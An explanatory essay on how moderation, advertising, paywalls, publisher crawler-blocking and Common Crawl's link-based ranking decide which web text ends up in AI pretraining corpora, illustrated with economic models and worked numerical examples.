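# How moderation, advertising, search ranking and paywalls shape the values in AI training text

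## How text gets from a website into a model's training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of existing text, called the pretraining corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), the data pipeline of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, became standard for nearly all its successors. GPT-3 needed 300 billion tokens, while OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a figure of more than 10 trillion.

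After pretraining, a model will continue any text a user supplies, but it follows instructions unreliably. Post-training, also called fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. In one common method, paid workers rank several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they ranked highest.

No one could write, or even read, ten trillion tokens of training text, so developers collect text that people wrote for other reasons, much of it from the web. By then, platforms have deleted some text, advertisers have paid for some subjects and avoided others, and publishers have put some of the best-edited prose behind paywalls. These are examples of upstream selection, which is everything that determines which text exists and which text a crawler can reach before an AI developer does any filtering.

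### Common Crawl and its filtered versions

A crawler is a program that visits web pages, saves a copy of each and records the links to visit later. Crawling the whole web is expensive, and many developers have instead relied on the archive of Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has saved samples of the public web since 2008 and gives them away. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, had earlier co-founded an advertising technology company that Google bought and built into its AdSense system. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla based partly on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, Baack (2024) describes the nonprofit's aim as giving researchers and small companies the kind of data that only a firm like Google could otherwise gather.

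Common Crawl is a small organization for how much depends on it. It reports about 18 staff in 2026 and an archive of more than 10 petabytes, and its July 2026 crawl alone contains 2.14 billion pages. The Elbaz family's foundation has paid for nearly all of this, though OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023, as reported in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

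Common Crawl deliberately does little to judge the content of its pages. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech in a country needs the archive to include it. A company training a chatbot mostly wants to exclude hate speech, along with menus, error messages and pornography, so developers work from filtered versions. A corpus filter is a rule or a trained classifier that keeps some crawled pages and drops others. Google researchers made C4, an early and much-used filtered version, from a single Common Crawl snapshot in 2019. Its rules included lists of banned domains and banned words, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Much of the archive drops out before anyone judges its content. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that only 112.7 billion of 194.9 billion page captures, or 58%, yielded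 at least 500 characters of clean text.

Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive contains a "very, very small" share of all known web addresses, and flatly rejected the claim, sometimes made, that language models have read the entire internet. The archive is also not a representative sample of the web.

### How much developers have relied on it

The standard figures come from Baack, who reviewed the papers on 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them (64%) used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The share may well be higher, because some developers (OpenAI for GPT-4, Meta for Llama 2) disclosed nothing about their data. These figures don't measure how much of each model's text came from Common Crawl.

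Bakshi (2024), in *Paper Summary*, a set of notes on Baack's study, reports that Common Crawl supplied 82% of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3 but 60% of the text used to train the model. The shares differ because OpenAI drew on its smaller sources more often than their size would imply. People often misquote the training share. Baack puts Common Crawl at more than 80% of the model's tokens.

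Developers have also used Common Crawl partly out of habit. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, added filtered Common Crawl data to its corpus partly because a model trained without it would have been hard to compare with earlier ones.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, with enforcement from August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that apparently still lack one.

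OpenAI lists Common Crawl among the sources for GPT-6 Astra, as it did for the earlier GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) also names Common Crawl as a source for Claude Opus 5, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes no other individual dataset. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists sectors such as education and law in the space for large public datasets but names no dataset there. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from the company formerly called xAI, gives only "publicly available sources from the Internet" in the same space.

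The form asks companies to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for text, images or another medium, according to the Spanish open-data portal datos.gob.es (2025). A company that names Common Crawl could therefore be drawing 4% or 90% of its public text from it, while one that names nothing may have no dataset above the threshold or may have filled in the form badly. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most providers acknowledged using well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none listed the specific websites they had crawled. Common Crawl is therefore still part of the training data of leading models in 2026, but outsiders cannot work out how large a part.

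According to the same summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers and train on user conversations, data from outside partners and synthetic text, which is text written by other models. Moderation, advertising and paywalls still affect which pages a company's own crawler can collect. Synthetic text isn't selected this way, but the models that wrote it learned from earlier corpora, so the same selection may still affect it indirectly.

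### The stages a text must survive

Six stages lie between a person having something to say and their words becoming tokens in a corpus. Different people control these stages, mostly without considering one another.

| Stage | Who decides | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the text | The writer | Income, attention, conviction, or fear of what publishing might cost |
| It stays online | Platforms, hosting companies, governments, the site's owner | Keeping users and advertisers, obeying or enforcing the law, saving the cost of a server |
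| Other sites link to it | Their owners and editors | Serving their own readers, or pushing a site up the search results |
| The site lets crawlers in | The publisher or platform | Protecting subscriptions, selling the data, sparing the servers |
| A crawler fetches it | Common Crawl, or a developer with its own crawler | Wide coverage on a fixed budget, without too much spam |
| It passes the filters | The developer, or whoever made the filtered version | Clean, useful and lawful text at low cost |

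AI developers control the last stage and part of the one before it. Hardly anyone involved in the first three stages is thinking about language models. The same was true of the fourth until demand for training data grew. In August 2025, according to a report in The Verge relayed by the programmer Simon Willison, Reddit announced that it would block the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public record of the web, from nearly everything but its homepage, because AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archive's copies.

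A site usually uses a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, and Common Crawl says its crawler, CCBot, complies. A login screen is harder to bypass, and Common Crawl does not collect pages behind one. This is why it lacks a lot of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out.

A crawler may take a long time to visit a page, even one that is online and open to crawlers. In August 2023 Common Crawl's database contained about 25 billion addresses, but each monthly crawl collected only three to five billion pages, about half of which earlier crawls had already fetched. Sites that can be reached from the rest of the web in few links get priority. The limit is partly a choice. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would go further into low-ranked pages and bring back more junk.

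A page that the crawler never fetches is missing from the archive, and no filter can recover it, as Common Crawl researchers Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) observe in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. Its text can still enter a corpus by other routes, such as a developer's own crawler, a licensing deal, or a copy on another site. Copies are common. In large mixed corpora such as the Pile and RedPajama, more than half of the documents have at least one duplicate, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

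### The arithmetic of survival

Small differences at each stage compound. Take any body of text worth tracking, such as posts by farmers, pages critical of a government, or everything in Welsh, and call it a group. Its survival rate at a stage is the fraction of its text that gets through. Multiply its starting share by its survival rate at every stage, then divide by the sum of the same product over all groups:

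final share of *g* = *p*(*g*) × *S*(*g*) ÷ Σ *p*(*h*) × *S*(*h*)

In this formula, *p*(*g*) is the group's starting share, *S*(*g*) is the product of its survival rates, and the sum runs over every group *h*, including *g*.

In an invented example, groups A and B start with 1,000 pages each. At four of the six stages, A keeps 90% of its pages and B keeps 70%. At the other two, both keep the same share. After the first of the four, A has 900 pages and B has 700, a split of 56 to 44 that few people would notice. After all four, A has 656 pages and B has 240, or about 73% and 27% of the corpus, although B lost only 30% of its remaining pages at each of those stages.

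The two stages where the groups fare alike don't affect the final ratio of A to B. Even a filter that discards nine-tenths of all text leaves the proportions unchanged if it discards the same share of each group. The final ratio depends on the ratio between the groups' rates at each of the other four stages, which is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.29. Multiplied over four stages, that gives about 2.7. A harsh filter can therefore change the proportions less than a mild one that removes a larger share of one group than of the other.

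The calculation is harder with real data because each rate has to describe the text that survived the earlier stages. Measuring the stages separately and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a platform deletes 30% of B's posts, and a corpus filter run on the original posts would also reject 30%. After both stages, B keeps 70% of its text if the filter would reject exactly the posts the platform deleted, but only 49% if the two judgments are independent.

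Copying and weighting can each push a group's factor above one. A press release reprinted by a hundred sites can appear many times in the corpus until someone removes the duplicates. Developers also choose how often to draw on each source. Common Crawl made up 82 percent of the tokens available for GPT-3 but only 60 percent of those used in training, so a token from the other sources came up about three times as often as one from Common Crawl.

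The first stage, whether text gets written at all, is the hardest to measure. Unwritten text leaves no trace, so researchers can't calculate what share of potential text survives this stage. To count self-censorship, or articles that went unwritten because no advertiser would have paid for them, they have to estimate what people would have written under other conditions. Most measurements start from published text instead, so they miss anything lost before publication.

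### What "values in a corpus" means

Here, "the values in a corpus" means which people, topics and evaluative stances it contains, and in what proportions. A corpus has no beliefs of its own, but a researcher could measure these proportions by labeling each passage by who is speaking, what they are discussing and whether they approve or disapprove of it, then calculating how much of the text has each combination of labels.

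The combination of labels matters because each can mislead on its own. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 passages of equal length about fishing quotas. Officials and journalists wrote 800 of them, of which 200 oppose the quotas. Fishing crews wrote the other 200, of which 180 oppose the quotas. Overall, 38% of the passages are opposed. If the forum where the crews wrote closes and their passages are lost, a count by topic shows only a modest fall, from 1,000 passages to 800. But the share opposed drops to 25%, and the dataset no longer includes anything by the crews, who have the most direct experience of the quotas.

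Of the three labels, topic is the easiest to assign. Web pages often don't name an author, so researchers use the site, country or language as a rough stand-in. Stance is harder still, because an article that quotes a racist slogan in order to condemn it can fool a simple classifier, and even careful human readers disagree about irony. People usually cite figures for what is easy to count. For instance, English makes up nearly half of a typical Common Crawl month, and the English part of C4 leans towards Wikipedia, patents and US news. These figures give some indication of who is speaking and on what subjects, but almost none of stance.

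The survival arithmetic gives the make-up of the corpus but not the values of a finished model, meaning the judgments and preferences that show in its answers. A group with 27% of the corpus does not necessarily shape 27% of the model's opinions. A pretrained model can continue a sermon or a pirate's diary, depending on the prompt. Post-training then favours some of those voices over others, so two companies could start from the same corpus and end up with assistants that disagree. A model may also need to have seen a view to recognize it or argue against it. Only experiments on models can show how far the make-up of the corpus affects their answers.

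## What economic theory predicts about moderation, advertising and paywalls

The survival arithmetic takes the rate at each stage as given. Economists use models to try to explain why the rates differ. They assume that a platform or publisher wants something specific, usually revenue, and work out what it would do to get it. This can suggest whose text is likely to disappear and under what conditions, but not how much.

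### When an ad-funded platform moderates

*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a single social media platform whose potential users differ in how extreme their posts are. "Extreme" here refers to content that nearly everyone finds offensive to some degree, such as threats, slurs or graphic violence, not to a position on the political left or right. Each user has a score *x* between 0 (mildest) and 1 (most extreme), and users are spread evenly across that range.

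A user gains *αx* from posting, so extreme users enjoy posting more, and *α* sets how much more. Everyone gains up to *v* from reading. Each post more extreme than the reader's own takes something away from that, and the worst posts take the most. Milder posts do no harm. The platform chooses a cut-off *y* and removes everything above it, and people who know their posts would disappear don't join. For everyone else, the benefit of joining is:

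*U*(*x*) = *αx* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²) ÷ 2

The last term adds up the harm from all posts between *x* and *y*. Mild users suffer most from it and also gain least from posting, so they are the first to leave. Setting *U* to zero gives the score of the mildest user who stays:

*x*(min) = √(*α*² + *y*² − 2*v*) − *α*

If the cut-off is √(2*v*) or lower, even a user with a score of 0 has no reason to leave, and *x*(min) is 0.

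Advertisers pay a fixed amount per user, so the platform wants the range from *x*(min) to the cut-off, *y*, to be as wide as possible. Raising the cut-off only adds users until it reaches √(2*v*). Beyond that point, raising it adds extreme users but drives away mild ones. The platform loses *y* ÷ √(*α*² + *y*² − 2*v*) mild users for each extreme user it gains. This ratio is greater than 1 when *α* is below √(2*v*), so the platform does best with a cut-off of √(2*v*). When *α* is above √(2*v*), the ratio is less than 1 and the platform does best by removing nothing.

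For example, if *v* is 0.18, then √(2*v*) is 0.6. With *α* at 0.3, a cut-off of 0.6 keeps 60% of users. Without moderation, the mildest user who stays has a score of about 0.55, so the platform keeps only 45%. With *α* at 0.8, posting matters more to people. An unmoderated platform then keeps about 67% of users, compared with 60% under the cut-off.

Which users stay matters more for a training corpus than how many stay. When *α* is 0.3, the moderated platform has users with scores from 0 to 0.6, while the unmoderated one has users from 0.55 to 1. Fewer than 5% of potential users would post on both. In this model, a platform that removes nothing still loses a great deal of text because mild users don't post there.

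Liu and colleagues' main results hold as long as readers give at least some weight to how extreme a post is in itself. In a version of the model where readers mind only the gap between a post's score and their own, moderation doesn't enlarge the audience, and the platform never moderates.

### Subscriptions and inaccurate tools

A subscription platform chooses both its fee and its moderation cut-off, and its revenue is the fee multiplied by the number of users. The fee drives away mild users, who gain least from joining. Extreme posts bother the remaining users less, so the platform has less reason to moderate. When it does moderate, though, it removes more posts than an ad-funded platform does. Its best cut-off is √(2*v* ÷ 3), compared with √(2*v*) for the ad-funded platform, because a low fee can attract mild users who enjoy the cleaner site.

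With *v* at 0.18, the formulas give these results:

| Value of posting (*α*) | Ad-funded platform | Subscription platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Moderates; keeps the mildest 60% | Moderates; keeps the mildest 35% |
| 0.3 | Moderates; keeps the mildest 60% | Doesn't moderate; keeps the most extreme 21% |
| 0.8 | Doesn't moderate; keeps the most extreme 67% | Doesn't moderate; keeps the most extreme 31% |

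The subscription platform stops moderating once *α* reaches about 0.26, while the ad-funded one continues up to 0.6. Subscription platforms should therefore have either the mildest text or the most extreme. The model's 2021 preprint, *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, gives LinkedIn as an example of the mild kind and Gab as an example of the extreme kind.

Liu and colleagues also looked at 103 real platforms and paid people to grade their written moderation policies. Only two did not moderate, and both relied on subscriptions. Among the rest, ad-funded platforms tended to have looser policies. These findings fit the model, but two platforms are a very small sample, and a written policy may differ from what moderators actually do.

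Real moderation tools also make mistakes. Shortly before 4 July 2018, Facebook's hate-speech detector removed a post containing part of the US Declaration of Independence, which refers to "merciless Indian savages". Liu and colleagues model such errors by giving posts above the cut-off a high chance of removal and posts below it a lower one. They find that the most profitable policy may remove a larger amount of moderate content than of extreme content.

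This happens because extreme users expect to lose their posts and stay away. Suppose a tool removes 90% of posts above the cut-off and, by mistake, 10% of those below it. If *v* is 0.18, *α* is 0.2 and losing a post lowers a user's payoff by 0.3, nobody above the cut-off joins, so every post the tool removes is moderate. A researcher who had only the list of removals might conclude that the platform favored extreme content, even though it had none.

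Better moderation tools don't necessarily produce milder text. Once a tool is fairly accurate, further improvement lets the platform relax its cut-off and admit more extreme users without losing mild ones. If users don't mind losing a post very much, an ad-funded platform may prefer a flawed tool to a perfect one that costs the same, because some extreme users will stay if their posts might not be removed. Liu and colleagues establish parts of these results by numerical search rather than algebra.

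### When advertisers care about the content

Advertisers in this model care only about audience size. In practice, many also care about brand safety, which means keeping their ads away from content that could harm their reputation. Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, include this concern in their model of an ad-funded platform. The "unsafe" content in their model isn't clearly illegal, and users may dislike or enjoy it. Tumblr, for instance, lost nearly 30% of its traffic after it banned pornography in late 2018 to protect advertisers.

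Removing unsafe content therefore reduces the damage to an advertiser's brand and changes the size of its audience. Let *λ* be the damage to each advertiser if all the unsafe content stays up, *φ* the benefit a user gets from that content, and *r* what an advertiser earns per user. In the simplest version of the model, removing all the unsafe content saves an advertiser *λ* but costs it *rφ* in lost audience. If *λ* is no greater than *rφ*, the platform does not moderate. If users dislike the content, *φ* is negative, and the platform always does at least some moderation.

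Platforms don't always moderate more when advertisers are more anxious about unsafe content. In Madio and Quinn's example, moderation is expensive and users slightly enjoy unsafe content. Their formula implies that the platform removes about 7% of this content when *λ*, the advertisers' level of anxiety, is 0.2, 12% when it is 0.4, and only 10% when it is 0.7. At 0.7, advertisers lose so much from the remaining unsafe content that the platform can't afford to win them back. If moderation is cheap, the platform removes more as *λ* rises.

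Competition between platforms can also weaken moderation. Users who enjoy unsafe content can move to a rival that moderates less, and stricter moderation attracts more ads, which all users dislike. Madio and Quinn find that more competition increases moderation only if users dislike unsafe content strongly enough.

The two models imply that different kinds of text will be missing from a corpus. In Liu and colleagues' model, the platform removes content its users find offensive, while in Madio and Quinn's it may remove content its users like. Advertisers worry about much more than abuse, and at least one brand-safety company also screens for natural disasters and plane crashes. Pressure from advertisers could therefore reduce the amount of text on subjects that hardly any readers object to.

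### Text that people decide not to write

Madio and Quinn treat the supply of posts as fixed. In Liu and colleagues' model, people can leave the platform but can't tone down what they write. In Bao and Liu's *Spiral of Silence* (2025), people decide whether to post based on the reaction they expect. Some users write toxic posts and others civil ones, and each user belongs to one of two political groups, one larger than the other. Readers dislike toxic posts and posts from the other group, even civil ones.

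On a platform where 70% of users belong to one group and 30% to another, a civil post by a member of the minority might reach 30 allies and 70 opponents. If the platform then removes toxic posts from both sides, civil posts get more attention, and the same post might reach 60 allies and 140 opponents. A majority member's post with the same reach would get 140 allies and 60 opponents. The extra attention encourages the majority writer and may silence the minority one, even though the platform removes posts regardless of their politics.

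Bao and Liu find this effect when the groups are very unequal in size and readers react strongly to which side a post comes from. Showing people mostly posts from their own side protects minority writers from hostility, but it reduces their reach and can bring toxicity back within each group.

An audit of removed posts would not detect this. It might find that the platform treated both groups identically, even if civil posts from one group were becoming rarer because people in that group had stopped writing them.

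### Why some text is free

Showing a web page to one more reader costs almost nothing. Whether a publisher charges readers depends mainly on who else will pay for the text to be read.

Suppose the most that readers would pay for a site is spread evenly between nothing and $1 a month, and each reader is also worth *b* dollars a month to the publisher in some other way, such as through advertising. At a price of *p*, a share 1 − *p* of readers subscribe, and the publisher earns (*p* + *b*) × (1 − *p*) per potential reader. The best price is (1 − *b*) ÷ 2. If *b* is 10 cents, the publisher should charge 45 cents, which shuts out 45% of readers. If *b* is 80 cents, it should charge 10 cents, but this earns only one cent more per potential reader than giving the text away, so free access is better if running the paywall costs more than that.

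*Keeping out the Masses* (2019) attributes publishers' move towards paywalls to the failures of advertising as a way to fund websites. The calculation above helps explain this move, because a fall in advertising income lowers *b* and raises the best price.

Readers can be valuable to a publisher even without advertising. A government, company or campaign may pay to have its views read, and charging readers a high price would defeat the purpose. Balan, DeGraba and Wickelgren model media owners who gain from persuading people. They find that mergers between firms with different ideologies increase the total amount of persuasion, unless each owner's gain from persuading more people shrinks too quickly. Readers who suspect that a text is meant to persuade them are also likely to pay less for it, which is another reason to give it away.

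Text that readers pay for is slanted too. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2004) assumes that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant their stories accordingly. Where readers share a belief, competition lowers prices, but every paper slants the same way. On divisive subjects, papers divide up the audience and move towards the extremes. A paywall therefore removes text slanted towards subscribers' beliefs, while much of the free text that remains serves advertisers or sponsors.

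### Which publishers shut out crawlers

A website can be free to human readers and still block crawlers. Many publishers used to let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them visitors. AI systems that answer questions directly send fewer visitors. Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, works out which publishers would respond by closing their sites to crawlers.

Each publisher in the model has a quality score *θ* between 0 and 1. If it stays open, it earns *r*(1 − *e*)*θ*, where *r* is its income from search visitors per unit of quality and *e* is the share of that income the AI system takes. If it closes, it earns *ωθ* − *κ*. Here *ω* is its income per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licensing, and *κ* is the cost of closing, which is the same for every publisher. A publisher stays open as long as:

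*θ* × (*ω* − *r*(1 − *e*)) ≤ *κ*

Suppose *r* is 1, *ω* is 0.6 and *κ* is 0.2. No publisher closes until the AI system takes 60% of search income. When it takes 80%, every publisher with a quality score above 0.5 has closed. A publisher with a score of 0.9 would earn 0.18 by staying open and 0.34 by closing, while one with a score of 0.3 would earn 0.06 by staying open and lose money by closing. If quality scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of the open web falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

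The best publishers leave first because the benefit of closing grows with quality while the cost doesn't. If the cost also grew in proportion to quality, *θ* would cancel out of the comparison, and either all publishers would close or none would. So the prediction depends on whether the cost of closing is smaller, relative to the benefit, for good publishers. That seems plausible for a famous newspaper whose readers visit it directly, and less so for an excellent small site that people find only through search.

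Peyronnet adds that publishers who stay open have less money for new writing. He also assumes, rather than derives, that they switch to material that dates quickly, such as live data. Above a certain level of *e*, new text no longer replaces what goes out of date, and the open web shrinks towards nothing. Competition between AI companies pushes *e* towards this level because each company keeps everything it takes but bears only part of the damage.

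The model leaves out publishers who want AI systems to repeat their views. Suppose a publisher gains an extra 0.2 when crawlers can read its site. In the example above, the publisher with a score of 0.9 would then earn 0.38 by staying open, more than the 0.34 it would earn by closing. Every publisher with this motive would stay open, however good its writing, while the best reader-funded text would still leave the open web.

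Publishers can now also charge crawlers. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes systems from Cloudflare and Amazon that let them do so, and a marketplace that Microsoft announced in February 2026 with partners including the Associated Press and Condé Nast. In Peyronnet's model, licensing income raises *ω*. If *ω* rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example, the score above which publishers block free crawling falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A company that pays can still train on these publishers' text, but Common Crawl, which gives its archive away, would lose access to it.

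### What this implies for the crawlable web

Logins keep Common Crawl out of many subscription communities and much of the large ad-funded platforms, so the moderation models are more relevant to open forums and comment sections. Under these models, sites that people visit mainly to read should have milder text than those they visit mainly to post on. Liu and colleagues do not estimate *α* or *v* for any real site, so the models predict only the direction of this difference, not its size.

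The moderation models also give every user equal weight, whereas a corpus gives more weight to users who write more. If extreme users write more, a site's text will be more extreme than its users. On the unmoderated ad-funded platform with *α* at 0.8, the average user has a score of 0.67. If the amount people write rises in proportion to their score, the average post has a score of 0.72. None of the moderation models includes where writers post after they leave a platform. If they post the same things on another open site, a crawler can still find the text.

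The theory of free and paid text predicts that publishers who depend on subscriptions should restrict AI crawlers sooner than those who depend on advertisers or sponsors. Popular sites restrict these crawlers more often than obscure ones, but popularity isn't a measure of quality or of income from readers. A better test would compare sites of similar size with different sources of income. If subscription-funded sites were just as open as the rest, that would count against the theory.

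These theories don't predict which political or moral views a crawl will favor, because that depends partly on how each side funds its writing. Mullainathan and Shleifer argue that a person who reads every paper could still get an unbiased picture, because opposing slants offset one another. The same would be true of a crawler that collected everything. But if one paper has loyal subscribers and puts up a paywall, while its opponent has a wealthy backer and stays free, the crawler gets only the opponent's slant.

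## How links and search ranking decide what Common Crawl fetches

Common Crawl's crawler can fetch only some of the pages whose addresses it has. The selection depends mainly on how other websites link to the site each page is on. Nobody reads the pages first, and Google's search results have no direct effect.

### How Common Crawl builds a monthly fetch list

The crawler works from a database of web addresses called the CrawlDb. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by the organization's main crawl engineer, gives the sources of new addresses. About 4 billion are links from the preceding crawl, and another 4 billion come from sitemaps, which are sites' published lists of their own pages. A one-day crawl starting from 40 million home pages supplies 1.5 billion more.

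For each address, the database holds a score, the date of the last fetch, the result of that fetch and the date the crawler last saw a link to the page. Nagel explained how software turns these records into a fetch list in a mailing-list reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*:

1. Start with the page's score, which comes largely from the rank of its domain (a registered name such as example.org).
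2. Add a little for each day since the last fetch, and more if the crawler has never seen the page before.
3. Subtract a little for each day since the crawler last saw a link to the page, and a set amount if the last visit found an error or an unchanged page.
4. Drop every page whose total is below a threshold.
5. Within each domain, take the highest-scoring pages until the domain reaches its limit, and skip the rest.

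In 2022 the limit was 35 million pages for a top-ranked domain, but only 1,000 for one that ranked below 64 million or was new to the crawler. At the lowest limit, the crawler could take all of a village history site with 300 pages, but only 0.5% of a forum with 200,000 threads and few links from outside. Separate limits apply to each host, meaning a single address within a domain, such as blog.example.org. When Allison (2024) asked in *URL seeds?* how the crawl now chooses its pages, Nagel replied that the approach was the same apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds.

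The February 2026 crawl contains 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million domains, an average of 57 pages per domain (Vaughan, 2026, *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*). Common Crawl's map of links for the same release contains 134.2 million domains, so the crawl covers about 28% as many. Some of the domains missing from the crawl are dead, full of spam or closed to the crawler.

Most of the pages in a crawl have been crawled before. Vaughan (2025) reports in *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* that 636 million of that month's 2.29 billion pages were new to the archive, so earlier crawls had already visited about 72% of them. The crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change, which leaves more room for new ones (Common Crawl, 2026).

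Besides rank, the crawler's language settings and location also influence what it collects. It runs from a data center in Virginia and asks websites for English first, so a site with several languages may send it the English version. Nearby servers also respond faster. Fetching the same amount of data took about three times as long from Chinese .cn domains as from Canadian .ca domains. Nagel lists all of these as reasons English may be overrepresented.

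### Harmonic centrality

Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it as:

*H*(*x*) = Σ 1 ÷ *d*(*y*, *x*)

Here *d*(*y*, *x*) is the fewest links a person would have to follow to get from site *y* to site *x*, and the sum runs over every other site. A site that links directly to *x* adds 1, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no route to *x* adds nothing.

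Suppose a fisheries ministry and a fishing crews' forum each have two websites linking to them. The ministry's links come from a newspaper and a university. Six other sites link to the newspaper, and twelve more sites each link to one of those six. The forum's links come from two personal blogs that no other site links to.

| Links away | Sites that can reach the ministry | Added to its score | Sites that can reach the forum | Added to its score |
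|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

If the newspaper then links to the forum, the forum gains 1 from the newspaper, 3 from the six sites behind it and 4 from the other twelve. Its score rises from 2 to 10, ahead of the ministry. It would have needed links from another eight isolated blogs to gain as much. An article accusing the crews of illegal fishing would raise the forum's score as much as one praising them.

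Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* prints the formula with distances measured outward from the site, the reverse of Boldi and Vigna's version. That would give a high rank to a directory that links to everything. The actual rankings fit Boldi and Vigna's version much better. In the late 2025 list in Yesilyurt (2026), *The Hidden Authority Signal*, Facebook comes first and Wikipedia fourteenth, while googleapis.com and gstatic.com are both in the top ten. Few people read those two sites, but millions of web pages load scripts, fonts or images from them, and Common Crawl counts these as links.

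PageRank, the measure that Google's founders introduced, gives more weight to links from important sites and divides each site's influence among all the sites it links to. Under harmonic centrality, by contrast, the newspaper could link to a thousand forums without reducing what each one gains. The choice of measure affects which sites rank highly. Nagel lists 26 .edu domains, nearly all American universities, and every one ranks higher by harmonic centrality than by PageRank. Stanford is 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank.

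Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because spammers find it harder to manipulate. Each domain a spammer registers can add at most 1 to a target's score. In a map of 134 million domains, a site within three links of half of them scores at least 22 million, so ten thousand spam domains would make little difference. But one link from a well-connected site can raise a score a great deal, and the measure does not keep out all spam. In October 2017, the crawler collected 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from a cluster of linked spam sites.

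The ranking also partly reproduces itself, because Common Crawl maps the links it found in three monthly crawls and uses the result to steer the next three. Links on pages that the crawler didn't fetch don't count. Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that it will never discover a site through links on Facebook, which blocks the crawler. If a community shares most of its links on closed platforms, those links don't count toward the ranking.

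### The sites that appear in every crawl

If Common Crawl prioritizes well-linked sites every month, its records should show it. To check, researchers have borrowed a method from ecology that estimates animal populations by catching, releasing and recatching animals.

Imagine an urn containing every address that the crawler could fetch. In each round, the crawler draws a fraction *c* of the addresses, called the coverage. Between rounds, a fraction *α* of them survive, and new ones replace the rest. If every address is equally likely to come up, the share of one crawl that reappears *t* rounds later is:

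overlap = *c* × *α*^*t*

In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) compared 15 crawls of German university websites from between 2013 and 2021. From the overlap between crawls, they estimated that each crawl covered about 46% of the pages it could have reached, and that 73% of pages survived from one year to the next. At those rates, about 34% of the pages in one crawl should reappear in a crawl a year later, and 25% in a crawl two years later.

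In July 2026, Paris and colleagues at Common Crawl added a second measurement, the number of different addresses that a series of crawls accumulates. In a uniform urn, the coverage *c* and the survival rate *α* determine this number too. If *c* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.9, for example, 45% of one crawl should reappear in the next, and in the long run about 18% of each crawl should be new to the archive. An archive that matches only one of these figures can't be a uniform urn.

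In a test of 51 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2025 that counted domains instead of pages, the overlaps between releases implied a higher survival rate than the count of new domains did. This makes sense if some domains come back every month while others come and go, because the overlaps mostly reflect the domains that keep coming back, and the count of new domains reflects those that come and go.

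The researchers therefore divided the urn into a core of domains that the crawler fetches every time and a changing remainder, which they call the shell. With this change, both measurements put the core at about 40% of all domains. The two measurements still gave somewhat different figures for the shell's coverage, which suggests that some shell domains come up more often than others.

The core makes up a larger share of each crawl than of all the domains that could be crawled, because the crawler always fetches the whole core. Suppose there are 1,000 domains and 400 of them, or 40%, are in the core. Paris and colleagues give a coverage of about 0.78 for Common Crawl's domains. If that figure applies to the shell, the 600 domains outside the core, the crawler fetches 468 of them along with all 400 core domains, so the core makes up 46% of the crawl. If the shell's coverage were 0.5, the core's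 share would be 57%.

The figure of 0.4 may be a little high. In the researchers' formula, the overlap between distant crawls falls towards the core's share of the urn, but it should fall towards the core's share of a crawl. If every shell domain in the example disappeared before the next crawl, 400 of the 868 fetched domains would still come back, which is 46%, while the core is only 40% of the urn. If the core's share of a crawl is 0.4 and the shell's coverage is 0.78, the core is about 34% of the urn. The other measurement doesn't have this problem, but Paris and colleagues consider it a less precise guide to the core's size.

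The effect on a training corpus depends on how many crawls the developer uses. In the example, a second crawl would pick up 103 of the 132 shell domains that the first one missed, even if no new ones appeared, and the core's share of the combined domains would fall from 46% to 41%. A developer who pools several years of crawls and deletes repeated pages should therefore get a smaller share of domains from the core than Google did when it made C4 from a single crawl.

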